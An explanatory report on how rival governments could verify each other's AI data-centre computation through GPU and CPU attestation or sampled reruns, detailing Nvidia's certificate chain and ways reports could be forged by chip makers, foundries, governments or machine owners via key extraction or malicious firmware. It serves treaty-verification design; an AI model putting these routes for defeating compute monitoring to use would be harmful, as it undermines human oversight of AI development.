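# Checking a rival's AI computation: chip attestation or independent reruns

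## What are attestation and reruns, and who has to be convinced?

AI verification means checking claims about how someone has built or used an AI system, such as which model ran, on what data and on how many chips. It is hardest when the two sides are governments that distrust each other. Each may want the other to keep certain limits in its AI data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, so neither government will readily hold back without evidence. Two methods could supply it. Attestation relies on signed reports from the AI chips themselves, which identify each chip and the software it loaded. A rerun repeats a sample of the declared work on equipment that the checking government trusts, and compares the results.

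In computer security terms, the prover runs the computation and must show that it followed the rules, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. The rivals could check each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in nuclear arms control, or rely on a third party like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

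### One rack, one hour

Suppose State A and State B have agreed that only models that have passed certain safety tests may serve the public at scale. A company in State A runs a data centre full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs. State A declares that one rack there (a cabinet holding 72 accelerators) served only an approved model between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March, and State B wants to check this.

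One hour on one rack is a tiny share of the activity such an agreement would cover. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A fleet of 10,000 accelerators runs for about 300,000 rack-hours in ninety days. State B cannot check them all, so it picked the hour on 3 March at random.

The word "only" makes the declaration harder to check, because State A is claiming both that the approved model answered the users' requests and that the rack did nothing else. A rack could answer every request with the approved model and use its spare capacity to train a banned one, and even perfect evidence about the requests would miss the violation. Evidence about this rack also can't show State B whether the safety tests behind the model's approval were good enough, or whether State A has a data centre it never declared. Baker and colleagues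 treat each of these as a separate subgoal of verification and argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest one, since a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection.

### The cryptographic tools

Both methods use a few cryptographic tools, the simplest of which is the hash. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, 64 characters in a common version. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or work back from the hash to the file. State B can therefore keep a one-line hash of the approved model, which may fill a terabyte, and use it to recognise the model later.

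A commitment is a hash that the prover sends in advance, which fixes the data it can show later without revealing that data yet. To commit to some data *m*, State A picks a long random number *r*, computes *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", and sends *c* to State B. When State A later opens the commitment by showing *r* and *m*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is *c*. State A cannot substitute other data, because it would need a second input with the same hash. The random number protects State A's data from guessing. Without it, State B could hash a likely user request and see whether the result matched *c*.

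To create digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly this message, but not that the message is true. A certificate is a signed message in which one party vouches that a public key belongs to a particular chip, person or company. Certificates can form a chain, in which the key certified by one is used to sign the next. The chain has to start with a key that the verifier accepts without further proof. That key, together with the party that issued it, is the root of trust.

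A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region of a chip meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Engineers call the use of such regions confidential computing. Its usual customers are firms that rent cloud machines and want to hide their work from the cloud provider. It also lets two parties run an agreed program on their pooled private data and see only the result.

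### Checking the rack in two ways

To check by attestation, State B asks for a signed report from each of the 72 accelerators and from the server processors that feed them. The report identifies the chip and lists its measurements, which are hashes of the firmware, software and settings that the chip recorded as it started. State B checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's maker, and compares the measurements with those of software that both states have inspected. Suppose the inspected software can load only a model whose hash is on the approved list, and keeps a signed log of all the work it runs. Valid reports at 14:00 and an unbroken log until 15:00 then support the declaration. State B receives hashes and signatures, and no part of the model or of any user's request leaves the building. This conclusion holds if the inspectors understood the software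 correctly, the chip measured what it actually loaded, and nobody has a copy of the chip's private key.

A rerun lets State B check the computation without trusting any chip in the rack. During the hour, State A records each request, each reply and the settings that produced it, and sends State B hashes of these records before learning which ones State B will check. State B then picks, say, 200 requests. State A takes those records and the approved model into a rerun facility, an isolated room or cluster from which only an agreed verdict leaves. Trusted machines there check the records and the model against their hashes, run the same requests through the model and compare the replies with the recorded ones. If another model had served the users, some of the replies would very probably differ. To establish that the rack did nothing else, State B also needs to know that the records cover all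 the traffic, perhaps by using a network tap (a device that copies the traffic on a cable for recording or hashing), and that the declared work was enough to keep the rack busy for the hour.

The two methods can overlap. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a scheme in which the prover's own hardware generates the commitments and a data centre that both sides oversee runs the checks later. The rerun is only as reliable as the commitments, so the verifier needs some reason to trust the device that made them.

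### Two fears

State B fears false evidence. State A might serve users with a banned model and hand over records that it produced afterwards with the approved one. It might extract a private key from one accelerator and sign whatever reports it likes, or have help from the company that made the chip. State A has intelligence services and physical possession of the machines, and State B has to assume that it will use both.

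State A fears theft because the declarations that Baker and colleagues envisage would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, and the data from both training and use. A competitor who copied the weights would have the product. The records of the hour on 3 March would also contain whatever users typed, which might include medical letters or a bank's source code, and the company that owns the rack must keep that confidential whatever its government has signed. Baker and colleagues note that facts about who owns how many chips are much less sensitive, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. There is no similar precedent for sharing facts about what the chips compute.

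Verifiers have secrets as well. Harack's example is a test for knowledge of biological weapons, whose questions may contain dangerous knowledge. A prover who saw the questions in advance could also train a model to pass. The usual remedy is to limit how much information gets out. If the checking program returns only "pass" or "fail", each answer carries one bit, while a terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits.

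That remedy works only if the hardware keeps the rest from leaking. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation, and he thinks companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today. But these parties were cooperating and had little reason to attack one another's machines. Harack doubts that today's confidential computing would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China, and Baker and colleagues also expect that attackers could break current versions. A failure would also hurt the prover more than the verifier, because the prover can never take back a copied model, while a verifier who comes to doubt an answer can ask for another check.

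### Whose chips

Attestation involves a third party besides the prover and the verifier, the chip's maker, which issues the certificates. According to Baker and colleagues, in typical designs the maker also decides which system software the chip will accept.

Most of these makers are American. Nvidia is the leading designer of accelerators, and its main rivals outside China, including AMD, Google and Amazon, are American too. Intel and AMD are the two established makers of server processors. Nvidia and AMD send their designs to outside manufacturers because they own no chip factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts the share of the world's most advanced AI chips made by TSMC of Taiwan at roughly 90 per cent. An accelerator in State A's rack could thus carry an American company's key on a chip made in Taiwan.

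Chinese companies design their own accelerators, the best known being Huawei's Ascend line, and Huawei and Hygon design server processors. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract manufacturer, makes chips for domestic designers. How far these chips can replace American supply is disputed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports remarks made that November by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending export controls, so his estimate of the gap deserves some caution. The low orders do suggest that Chinese chips will make up a growing share of those in Chinese data centres.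 Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the designers that have built confidential computing into their chips or announced plans to.

The trouble with attestation therefore depends on whose chips stand in whose building.

| Rack located in | Accelerators from | Verifier | Main worry about the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia | China | Washington could press Nvidia to help produce false reports |
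| China | Nvidia | United States | Beijing, as prover, may suspect that the chips leak its secrets |
| China | Huawei | United States | Beijing could press Huawei to help produce false reports |

China has reason to worry in two of the three cases, so American dominance in chip design matters a great deal to it. In the third case, the United States is in the position that China is in in the first. That case will become more common if Chinese chips displace American ones.

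### What governments have agreed so far

None of the AI undertakings that Washington and Beijing announced in autumn 2026 requires attestation, reruns or any other technical check. After their leaders met in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), scheduled an AI dialogue for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, and in both versions the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November, agreeing, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military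 AI* (2026). Rerunning a rack's work would do little to enforce such a rule, because the rule governs who gives an order, and the computation may look the same whether or not a human gave it.

Wider initiatives have not filled the gap. The Government.nl text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens by declaring that responsibility is shared and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the call and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA considered it too weak. The United States and China stayed out. Later that month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according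 to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) does not describe the methods.

Researchers disagree about how soon a government could demand more. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they installed special-purpose verification hardware and built a data centre that both sides had checked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found much less agreement on verification mechanisms inside the chips. Its experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars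 to "total impossibility".

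## What does a GPU's attestation report prove, and whose keys stand behind it?

A valid attestation report from an Nvidia GPU is evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip answered a verifier's question at a known moment, while running Nvidia-signed firmware with the chip's protective settings on. The report does not identify the AI model on the chip or the work the chip is doing. State B can learn about those only from the software that feeds the GPU, and evidence about that software comes in a separate report signed by an Intel or AMD processor.

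Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Suppose the 72 accelerators in State A's rack are B200s, in nine servers of eight.

### From the factory to the verifier

In the factory, each GPU receives its own private identity key as a pattern of fuses, tiny one-way switches in the silicon. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host (the server that holds the GPU) never have access to this key. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, found five certificates in the full chain. Nvidia's root certificate certifies a second one for the GPU model, which certifies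 a third for the authority that provisions individual chips. That authority signs the individual GPU's certificate, and the GPU's identity key signs the last certificate, for the key that will sign reports. The top three come from Nvidia's driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU. Because State A controls the machine that runs the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

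When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, a process called secure boot. A small processor on the chip, the foundation security processor, starts first and checks the signature on the firmware of the GPU system processor, which manages the chip. The GPU system processor then starts the secure processor, which decrypts and verifies data arriving from outside. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes limits of secure boot. Signed firmware may still have flaws, or Nvidia may no longer approve of it, and whoever controls the host can change the GPU's security settings. Attestation is meant to reveal such problems.

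During start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware it has loaded and derives the attestation key from the result. The signature on a report therefore depends on both the chip and the firmware it loaded.

The GPU then needs a private connection to the software that will use it, which runs, along with the driver, in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one server can run many of them under a controlling program, the hypervisor. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that the hypervisor and its operator can't read it. The driver and the GPU set up their connection with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a channel that others can read (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). On an H100, they derive 44 keys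 from that secret and use them to protect the traffic between processor and GPU.

The verifier sends a random number it has never used before. The GPU includes the number in the report and signs the whole report, so State A cannot pass off last week's report as today's. State B has to choose the number itself. Intel's (2026) client software for checking a GPU on its own generates the number on the machine being checked. That is fine for a customer checking a machine it has rented, but under a treaty it would let State A pick the number and prepare the report in advance.

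The signed report contains 64 records, each holding the hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also contains a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Hashing everything on the chip would be impractical, so Nvidia's engineers chose the parts that matter most to security. The verifier compares these hashes with reference files that Nvidia publishes for each release and signs under a separate certificate chain. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asked whether anyone could reproduce the hashes independently, without querying a GPU. The reply did not give a way to do so.

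The verifier also asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain, as Nvidia might after learning that someone had extracted a key. Nvidia signs each answer, which can be "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The example answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day.

| Step | Who must be honest | Can State B check it without Nvidia's online service? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Nvidia and the factories, which must keep no copy | No, and the service can't show it either |
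| Certificates | Nvidia, which must certify only real GPUs | The signatures, yes |
| Secure boot | Nvidia, which must sign only sound firmware | No, the check happens inside the chip |
| Encrypted session | The supplier of the driver and the maker of the processor | Only through the processor's own report |
| Random number | State B alone | Yes |
| Signed measurements | Nvidia, whose hardware and firmware take them | The signature, yes, but not the accuracy |
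| Reference values | Nvidia | The comparison, yes, once it has the files |
| Revocation | Nvidia | Only with a recent copy of Nvidia's answers |

Nvidia also runs a remote service that does the whole comparison and returns a signed verdict. State B could avoid relying on that verdict by running Nvidia's local verifier, a program that checks the signatures and compares the hashes. In the workflow described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the program still fetches the reference files and revocation answers from Nvidia. Trust Outpost, a product for sites with no internet connection, stores copies of both on the premises. Access to it requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

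If China were State B, inspecting an American data centre, it could keep the reference files for the releases it cares about and go on comparing hashes even if Nvidia cut it off, by choice or under orders from Washington. But its information about revoked keys would soon be out of date. Even with Nvidia's service running, China would be relying on Nvidia, an American company, to report leaks of Nvidia's own keys.

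### Why the processor has to report as well

The developer on the forum had loaded a modified driver for an unrelated experiment and found that the GPU still passed attestation. The reply explained that the "driver" hashes cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself. A driver under State A's control could therefore send the GPU a banned model, and the GPU's report would still pass.

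The processor's report is meant to catch this. Recent Intel and AMD server processors measure a confidential virtual machine as it starts, including the driver if the machine's image contains it, and sign the result with keys that lead to Intel's or AMD's own root. Intel recommends checking the processor's and GPU's reports together and offers a service that does this. Intel's servers verify the processor's report, forward the GPU's to Nvidia's remote service, and return both results in one signed document. If Nvidia's service is down, the customer gets no document. Intel has an option to check the GPU's report locally, but this also depends on Nvidia for reference files and revocation status.

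State B also needs evidence that the two reports come from the same machine. Otherwise State A could combine a clean processor report from one server with a clean GPU report from another. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services, links them. The first program to run in Tinfoil's virtual machine fetches the GPU's report, checks it and adds the result to the report that the processor signs. State B can trust the link as far as it trusts that program, whose hash is in the processor's report.

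The extra signature gives State B another company to trust, because either Intel or Nvidia could undermine the evidence without the other's help. If Intel certified a false measurement, State A could run any software it liked in the virtual machine and feed the results to a genuine GPU. If Nvidia certified a GPU that did not exist, the real one could be doing banned work elsewhere. The next section covers how a maker or a thief might abuse the keys.

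### From one GPU to a whole rack

Large models run on many GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. Early releases for Hopper could put only one GPU in a confidential virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, can include all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them, and the attestation covers all of them. Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance.

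A cloud customer can accept unencrypted links if it trusts the staff not to tamper with the wiring, but State B cannot trust the staff because they work for the prover. Gu and colleagues note that someone with access to the links or switches might observe the traffic or alter it, and altering it would not change any measurement in a report. This currently matters for China because the H200s it can buy under licence belong to the Hopper generation.

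Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The feature took time to reach customers. Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential computing across eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month (Nvidia, 2025) listed Blackwell only in single-GPU mode. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with the 590 version of the driver. The slowdown seems modest. In Nvidia's own benchmark, which served a 397-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen on B300s, confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1 and 7.5 per cent. A treaty that required the mode on every rack would probably not fail because of lost performance.

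Intel's service also accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so State B would need nine requests to cover State A's rack. It would also need its own list of chip identities to confirm that the nine groups made up the whole rack.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is supposed to remove the limit of eight. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera processors, and Nvidia advertises confidential computing across all of it. StorageReview reports that every connection inside the rack carries encrypted data. In May, Red Hat (2026) still described support for Rubin as still to come.

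Rubin also changes who signs the attestation. The Vera processor has its own confidential computing capabilities, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, so a Rubin rack would not need a processor from Intel or AMD. Nvidia could then vouch for both the software and the GPUs. This would be simpler for State B, which would have to trust one company instead of two, but no other company could vouch for any part of the rack.

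### What outside researchers could and couldn't reconstruct

Nvidia publishes overviews of this system but keeps most of the details private, so Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from the outside. Their test machine had two AMD server processors and eight H100s. Nvidia's multi-GPU mode did not work on their host, so they assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine and studied that setup. They added monitoring code to the parts of the driver whose source is public, ran the closed parts with modified libraries to observe their inputs and outputs, and checked their observations against Nvidia's patents.

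They mapped the security processors, their startup order, the certificate chain, the 44 session keys and six data paths between the CPU and GPU. They also tested the firewall that should block the host from the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. A program read all of the roughly 4.2 million register positions, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. With the mode on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values.

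The encryption between processor and GPU covered most of the contents but missed some of the metadata. For example, the payloads of the commands that manage the GPU were encrypted, but an attacker on the host could read the data that tracks the queue and might be able to change it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The team thought this could partly undermine the integrity of the computation, recommended encrypting the metadata as well, and reported all its findings to Nvidia. In a commercial cloud, the attacker on the host would be an intruder or a rogue employee, but under a treaty it could be State A itself, working openly in its own building.

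The researchers could not answer several questions because the firmware is closed. Nvidia's patents and a talk by its engineers conflict on whether the secure processor or the foundation security processor produces the attestation report. The team could not settle this, but argued that it makes no difference to security because the user has to trust both. It also couldn't find out what the 1,042 readable positions do, or why they need to stay readable. Most seriously, it could not establish how CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, protects the model weights, the user's data and the programs on their way to the GPU. The team's table of findings has question marks for both confidentiality and integrity on this route, and the text offers only what the team calls "reasoned speculation".

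The experiments used H100s and drivers that Nvidia has since replaced, so the particular leaks may be gone, but the difficulty of inspecting Nvidia's firmware is more lasting. State B can learn from a measurement which version a GPU runs, but without the source code, its engineers would know about as much as the IBM team did about what that version does. A government could put more people on the problem, and Nvidia could agree to open its code to inspectors. But because Nvidia is a foreign company, State B could demand that access through a treaty with State A only if State A could compel Nvidia to provide it.

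### What a valid report leaves open

Even if every report from the rack at 14:00 is valid and nobody has stolen or misused a key, State B doesn't know what the rack did between 14:00 and 15:00.

Nvidia describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", and the processor's report likewise records what the virtual machine contained when it started. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who broke into the machine's operating system afterwards could replace programs or change configuration files without changing the start-up measurement. The measurement may also be incomplete. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's confidential AI service, it found that the measurement left out settings that affected the machine's behaviour, such as environment variables. Requesting a new GPU report every few minutes would confirm that the GPU's firmware and settings were still in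 order, but it would reveal little about the software in the virtual machine. State B therefore has to rely on making that software hard to alter, usually by leaving out everything the machine doesn't need, including remote logins and tools for installing programs.

Intel's published sample result for two Blackwell GPUs covers the chip's identity and model, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on and debugging is off, and the state of the certificates. The approved AI model's hash can enter the record only if the software in the virtual machine computes it. Even if that software is intact, State B has to inspect it to know that it hashes all the weights and then uses only those weights.

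The server's hypervisor belongs to State A, and Gloria Z observes that it could start a second confidential virtual machine with another model and no monitoring. Neither machine can inspect the other. Nvidia's design gives each GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so the second machine would need its own GPUs, but these may be easy to find. On the IBM team's server, the confidential virtual machine held one GPU, and the other seven were available for any purpose. State A could also take a GPU away from the monitored machine, reset it and give it to another. The reset wipes the GPU's memory and session keys to protect the previous user's secrets, which also removes the traces of whatever the GPU did between two reports. To detect this, State B would need the monitored software's log to show the interruption, and would have to ask about it.

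Attestation can't reveal chips that never report. The owner controls whether confidential mode is on, and a GPU with it off will still run any work, without the protections. If a chip is missing from State A's inventory, State B won't know to expect a report from it. Small omissions could matter at a large site. Gloria Z estimates that one per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days. A missing report doesn't prove cheating, either. Nvidia's protections don't cover an owner who cuts the power or the network, and State B could not easily tell this from an ordinary fault. The agreement would need to set how long a GPU may go without reporting and who may then inspect it.

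### Chinese chips and their signers

Chinese processors offer attestation too, and Chinese companies hold the root keys. Hygon's server processors grew out of a design that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture, and their counterpart to AMD's confidential virtual machines is called CSV. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the certificates lead up to a root key that Hygon controls.

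Huawei researchers have published a prototype of confidential computing, including attestation, for the company's Ascend accelerators. There is much less public documentation, at least in English, of a working Ascend service with reference values and revocation checks like Nvidia's. Until Huawei describes one in detail, it is hard to say whether an Ascend rack could take part in the kind of check State B wants.

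An attestation report from a Chinese operator's machine may be signed with an American company's key. Gloria Z names Tencent among the cloud companies that offer confidential virtual machines, and notes that such services often run on Intel or AMD processors. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify an Intel or AMD processor for confidential mode on Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, which include the H200, so operators who want to use that mode have little choice. Pairing H200s with Hygon processors would fall outside the combinations that Nvidia documents. If Chinese operators move to Huawei accelerators and Chinese processors, American inspectors will need reference values and revocation status from Huawei and Hygon.

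## Who could make an attestation report lie?

Anyone who holds a private key that the maker has certified can sign a report containing whatever measurements they like. Gloria Z points out that they don't even need a chip, and that anyone who can certify new keys can do the same. State B would find the signatures valid and accept the report. The maker, a government with power over the maker, the foundry that manufactures the chips, or the owner of the machines could corrupt the evidence in this way. They have different motives, and State B would be more likely to catch some of them than others.

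### The maker

Nvidia could certify a key for a GPU that does not exist. A program elsewhere in State A could then use the key to answer State B's random numbers and report approved firmware, while the real GPU ran a banned model with its protections off. An inspector could expose this by visiting the rack and sending a random number directly to the GPU, which would answer under a different identity or not at all. State B could also record the identity of every GPU when State A installs it and reject reports from any others.

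If Nvidia had kept copies of real GPUs' identity keys, State B would be much less likely to find out. The GPU would pass the inspector's test, and State A could use the copied key between visits. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research company, explains that someone often generates the key outside the chip and then burns it into the fuses, and that person can keep a copy. In other designs the chip generates its own key from electrical noise. Nvidia says that software, firmware and the host never have access to the key, but this covers only the finished GPU, not what happened in the factory. For some components of its switch systems, Nvidia also says that only the component has its key, but State B can't test this either. Flashbots notes that a malicious change to the circuits exists physically, so an inspector might find it. But a chip whose key someone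 has copied may look exactly like any other.

The GPU will start any firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could also sign a version that ignored the rules while appearing to follow them. Nvidia would have to publish a reference value matching the new version's hash, or State B's comparison would fail. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia usually distributes GPU firmware with its driver releases, so outside researchers could obtain the harmful version, study it, and use the signature to prove that it came from Nvidia. Nvidia would therefore risk being caught, unless the flaw looked like an ordinary programming mistake. State B could refuse every new version until its own engineers had examined it. But Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat old versions as insecure as soon as a fix appears, so State B would have to choose between firmware with known holes and firmware that it hasn't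 inspected.

The maker can also cause honest reports to fail. Nvidia could revoke a good certificate, withdraw its reference files or stop answering queries. State B would notice immediately but might not learn why. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a field in the attestation result that gives the reason if Nvidia has revoked the certificate behind a reference file. But Nvidia supplies that reason, so State B could not easily tell whether the cause was a leaked key or a political order. The treaty would need a rule for such failures. Counting them against State A would let a hostile maker put an honest government in breach, while excusing them would let State A ask a friendly maker to fail checks it wanted to avoid.

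Finally, the maker could build a chip, or sign firmware, that leaks the prover's secrets. The data would normally have to leave the building over cables that the operator controls, and the operator would probably notice a terabyte of model weights being sent out. A small leak would be easier to miss. Every attestation report goes from the chip to a rival government, and a malicious chip could hide information in the signature, part of which looks random to outsiders. The signatures in Nvidia's switch systems are 768 bits long, so leaking a terabyte would take at least ten billion reports, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in one. The key would be valuable to a rival that had already copied the encrypted weights.

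### A government behind the maker

A chip maker has little to gain from helping its government cheat on a treaty, but the government may gain a great deal. Gloria Z includes leverage over chip makers among the powers of the adversary a treaty must withstand. A government could order the maker to help, pay it, place agents among its staff, or steal its signing key.

State B would see the same valid reports whether the company was ordered to help with the fraud or an intelligence service stole its key, but more people could reveal an order. The order would pass through managers, lawyers and engineers, any of whom might talk to a journalist or defect. If the key were stolen, perhaps nobody at the company would know.

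The processor's separate signature gives China little protection against this, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American and Washington would need to win over only one of them. Gloria Z thinks depending only on makers based in one country is probably unacceptable. If American data centres used Chinese processors from Hygon, China might have more confidence in the report on the software, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the report on the GPU.

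A government can also use a maker to frame its rival. Suppose that China runs Nvidia GPUs and the United States is the verifier. With a copy of one GPU's identity key from Nvidia, the United States could produce a valid report that falsely shows the GPU running forbidden firmware. China would know that the report was false but would struggle to prove it. Requiring the operator to sign every report it hands over, and rejecting any report without that signature, would remove most of this danger.

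### The foundry and everyone after it

A foundry receives the chip's design as a file and prints it in layers on silicon. Packaging and testing follow, and these steps may give as many as ten parties access to the chip before it reaches the buyer, according to Flashbots.

None of these parties can issue certificates in Nvidia's name. But if one of them read the key from a chip before its defences were active, Nvidia might certify that key without knowing it had been stolen, and the thief could then forge reports for a genuine chip. A foundry could also add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuits that might disable a defence or leak a key. Inspectors might find it, though Flashbots warns that current imaging doesn't work well on the tiny features of advanced chips.

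TSMC has no obvious stake in whether the United States or China keeps a treaty on AI, and it has a large business to lose. An intelligence service with an agent in a foundry or a testing firm would have a motive, whichever side it worked for. If Huawei's accelerators come from SMIC, the United States would have to worry about both the designer and the foundry, because they are Chinese companies.

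Flashbots suggests describing a system's security by how many of the parties involved have to be honest. For attestation as it works today, nearly all of them do, because a single dishonest party with a copy of the key can forge a report.

### The owner of the machine

The chips' owner could do it without the maker's help, because it keeps them in its own building for years. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm published TEE.fail, in which they used physical access to extract attestation keys from processor TEEs. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for auditing secret software, puts the cost of the equipment below a thousand dollars, so the attack is not limited to superpowers. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because that relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

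In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025). Gu and colleagues place sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU itself outside the threat model for Nvidia's protections, and note that such attacks would be difficult and might well destroy the chip.

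The makers' position is reasonable for customers who rent cloud servers, since the cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential virtual machines, explains that the design assumes the cloud company might misuse the hypervisor but will not physically attack the chips. Under a treaty, whoever hosts the chips is State A or a company subject to its laws.

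Several research groups have tried to repair attestation after these attacks, but their proposals all depend on a trusted host. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral third party with no incentive to attack either side. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds a second signed report to show that the machine is in a known cloud provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses an attacker who passes off its own machine as a trustworthy organisation's, but assumes that the attacker can't reach that organisation's real machines. These ideas would help a company that rents servers, but they can't help State B while the rack is in State A's building, because State B would have to trust the party it is checking.

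State B has few ways to discover that State A has extracted a key. The forged report carries a genuine certificate, and the maker won't revoke the certificate if it doesn't know about the theft. Cameras and seals might reveal that someone had opened a server, but only if State B controlled them and could be sure they had been working since before the server arrived.

### Whose chip, whose building, whose check

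An attack by the chip's owner is a danger whichever company made the chip, but the danger from the maker's government depends on who made the chip, who operates it and who verifies the work.

| Maker's state | Operator | Verifier | What the maker's state could gain from forged reports | What it could gain from leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | China | A clean record for its own banned work | Little, since the operator is already under its laws |
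| United States | China | United States | Only false evidence against China | Chinese models, data and user records |
| China | China | United States | A clean record for its own banned work | Little, since the operator is already under its laws |
| China | United States | China | Only false evidence against the United States | American models, data and user records |
| United States | An American ally | China | A clean record for the ally | The ally's secrets |

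Forgery by the maker matters most when the maker's state is also the prover, because the verifier then relies on evidence that the state it is checking can forge. Leakage matters most when a rival of the maker's state operates the chips, because they then hold secrets that the maker's state wants.

As long as all the chips are American or Chinese, one government always has reason to worry. If the two countries swapped suppliers, with American data centres running on Huawei accelerators and Chinese ones on Nvidia's, neither government could ask its own chip makers to falsify reports in its favour. But each would be running its most valuable models on its rival's hardware, which neither is likely to accept. A chip maker in a neutral country might avoid the problem, though only if neither government could pressure it or place an agent inside it.

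China could also worry about an American chip maker when the operator is in another country (last row of the table). Washington might shield an ally's data centre to protect a joint project, and China would then face the same risk of forged reports as with a data centre in Virginia.

### Would discovery ruin the maker?

Commercial risk may deter companies from helping to forge reports. Nvidia sells GPUs around the world, and proof that it had forged attestations could drive away customers who pay for confidential computing. *Proof of Cloud* similarly assumes that cloud providers won't attack their own machines because doing so would hurt their reputations.

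This deterrent depends on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the loss. If exposure would cost a maker a trillion dollars in market value and the chance of exposure is one in a thousand, the expected loss is a billion dollars, which a rich government could cover. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is a hundred billion. The threat of ruin should therefore work well against harmful firmware, because many people could get the signed file and trace it to the maker. It works much less well against a copied key that State A uses for a few racks, because the fraud might come out only if someone talked.

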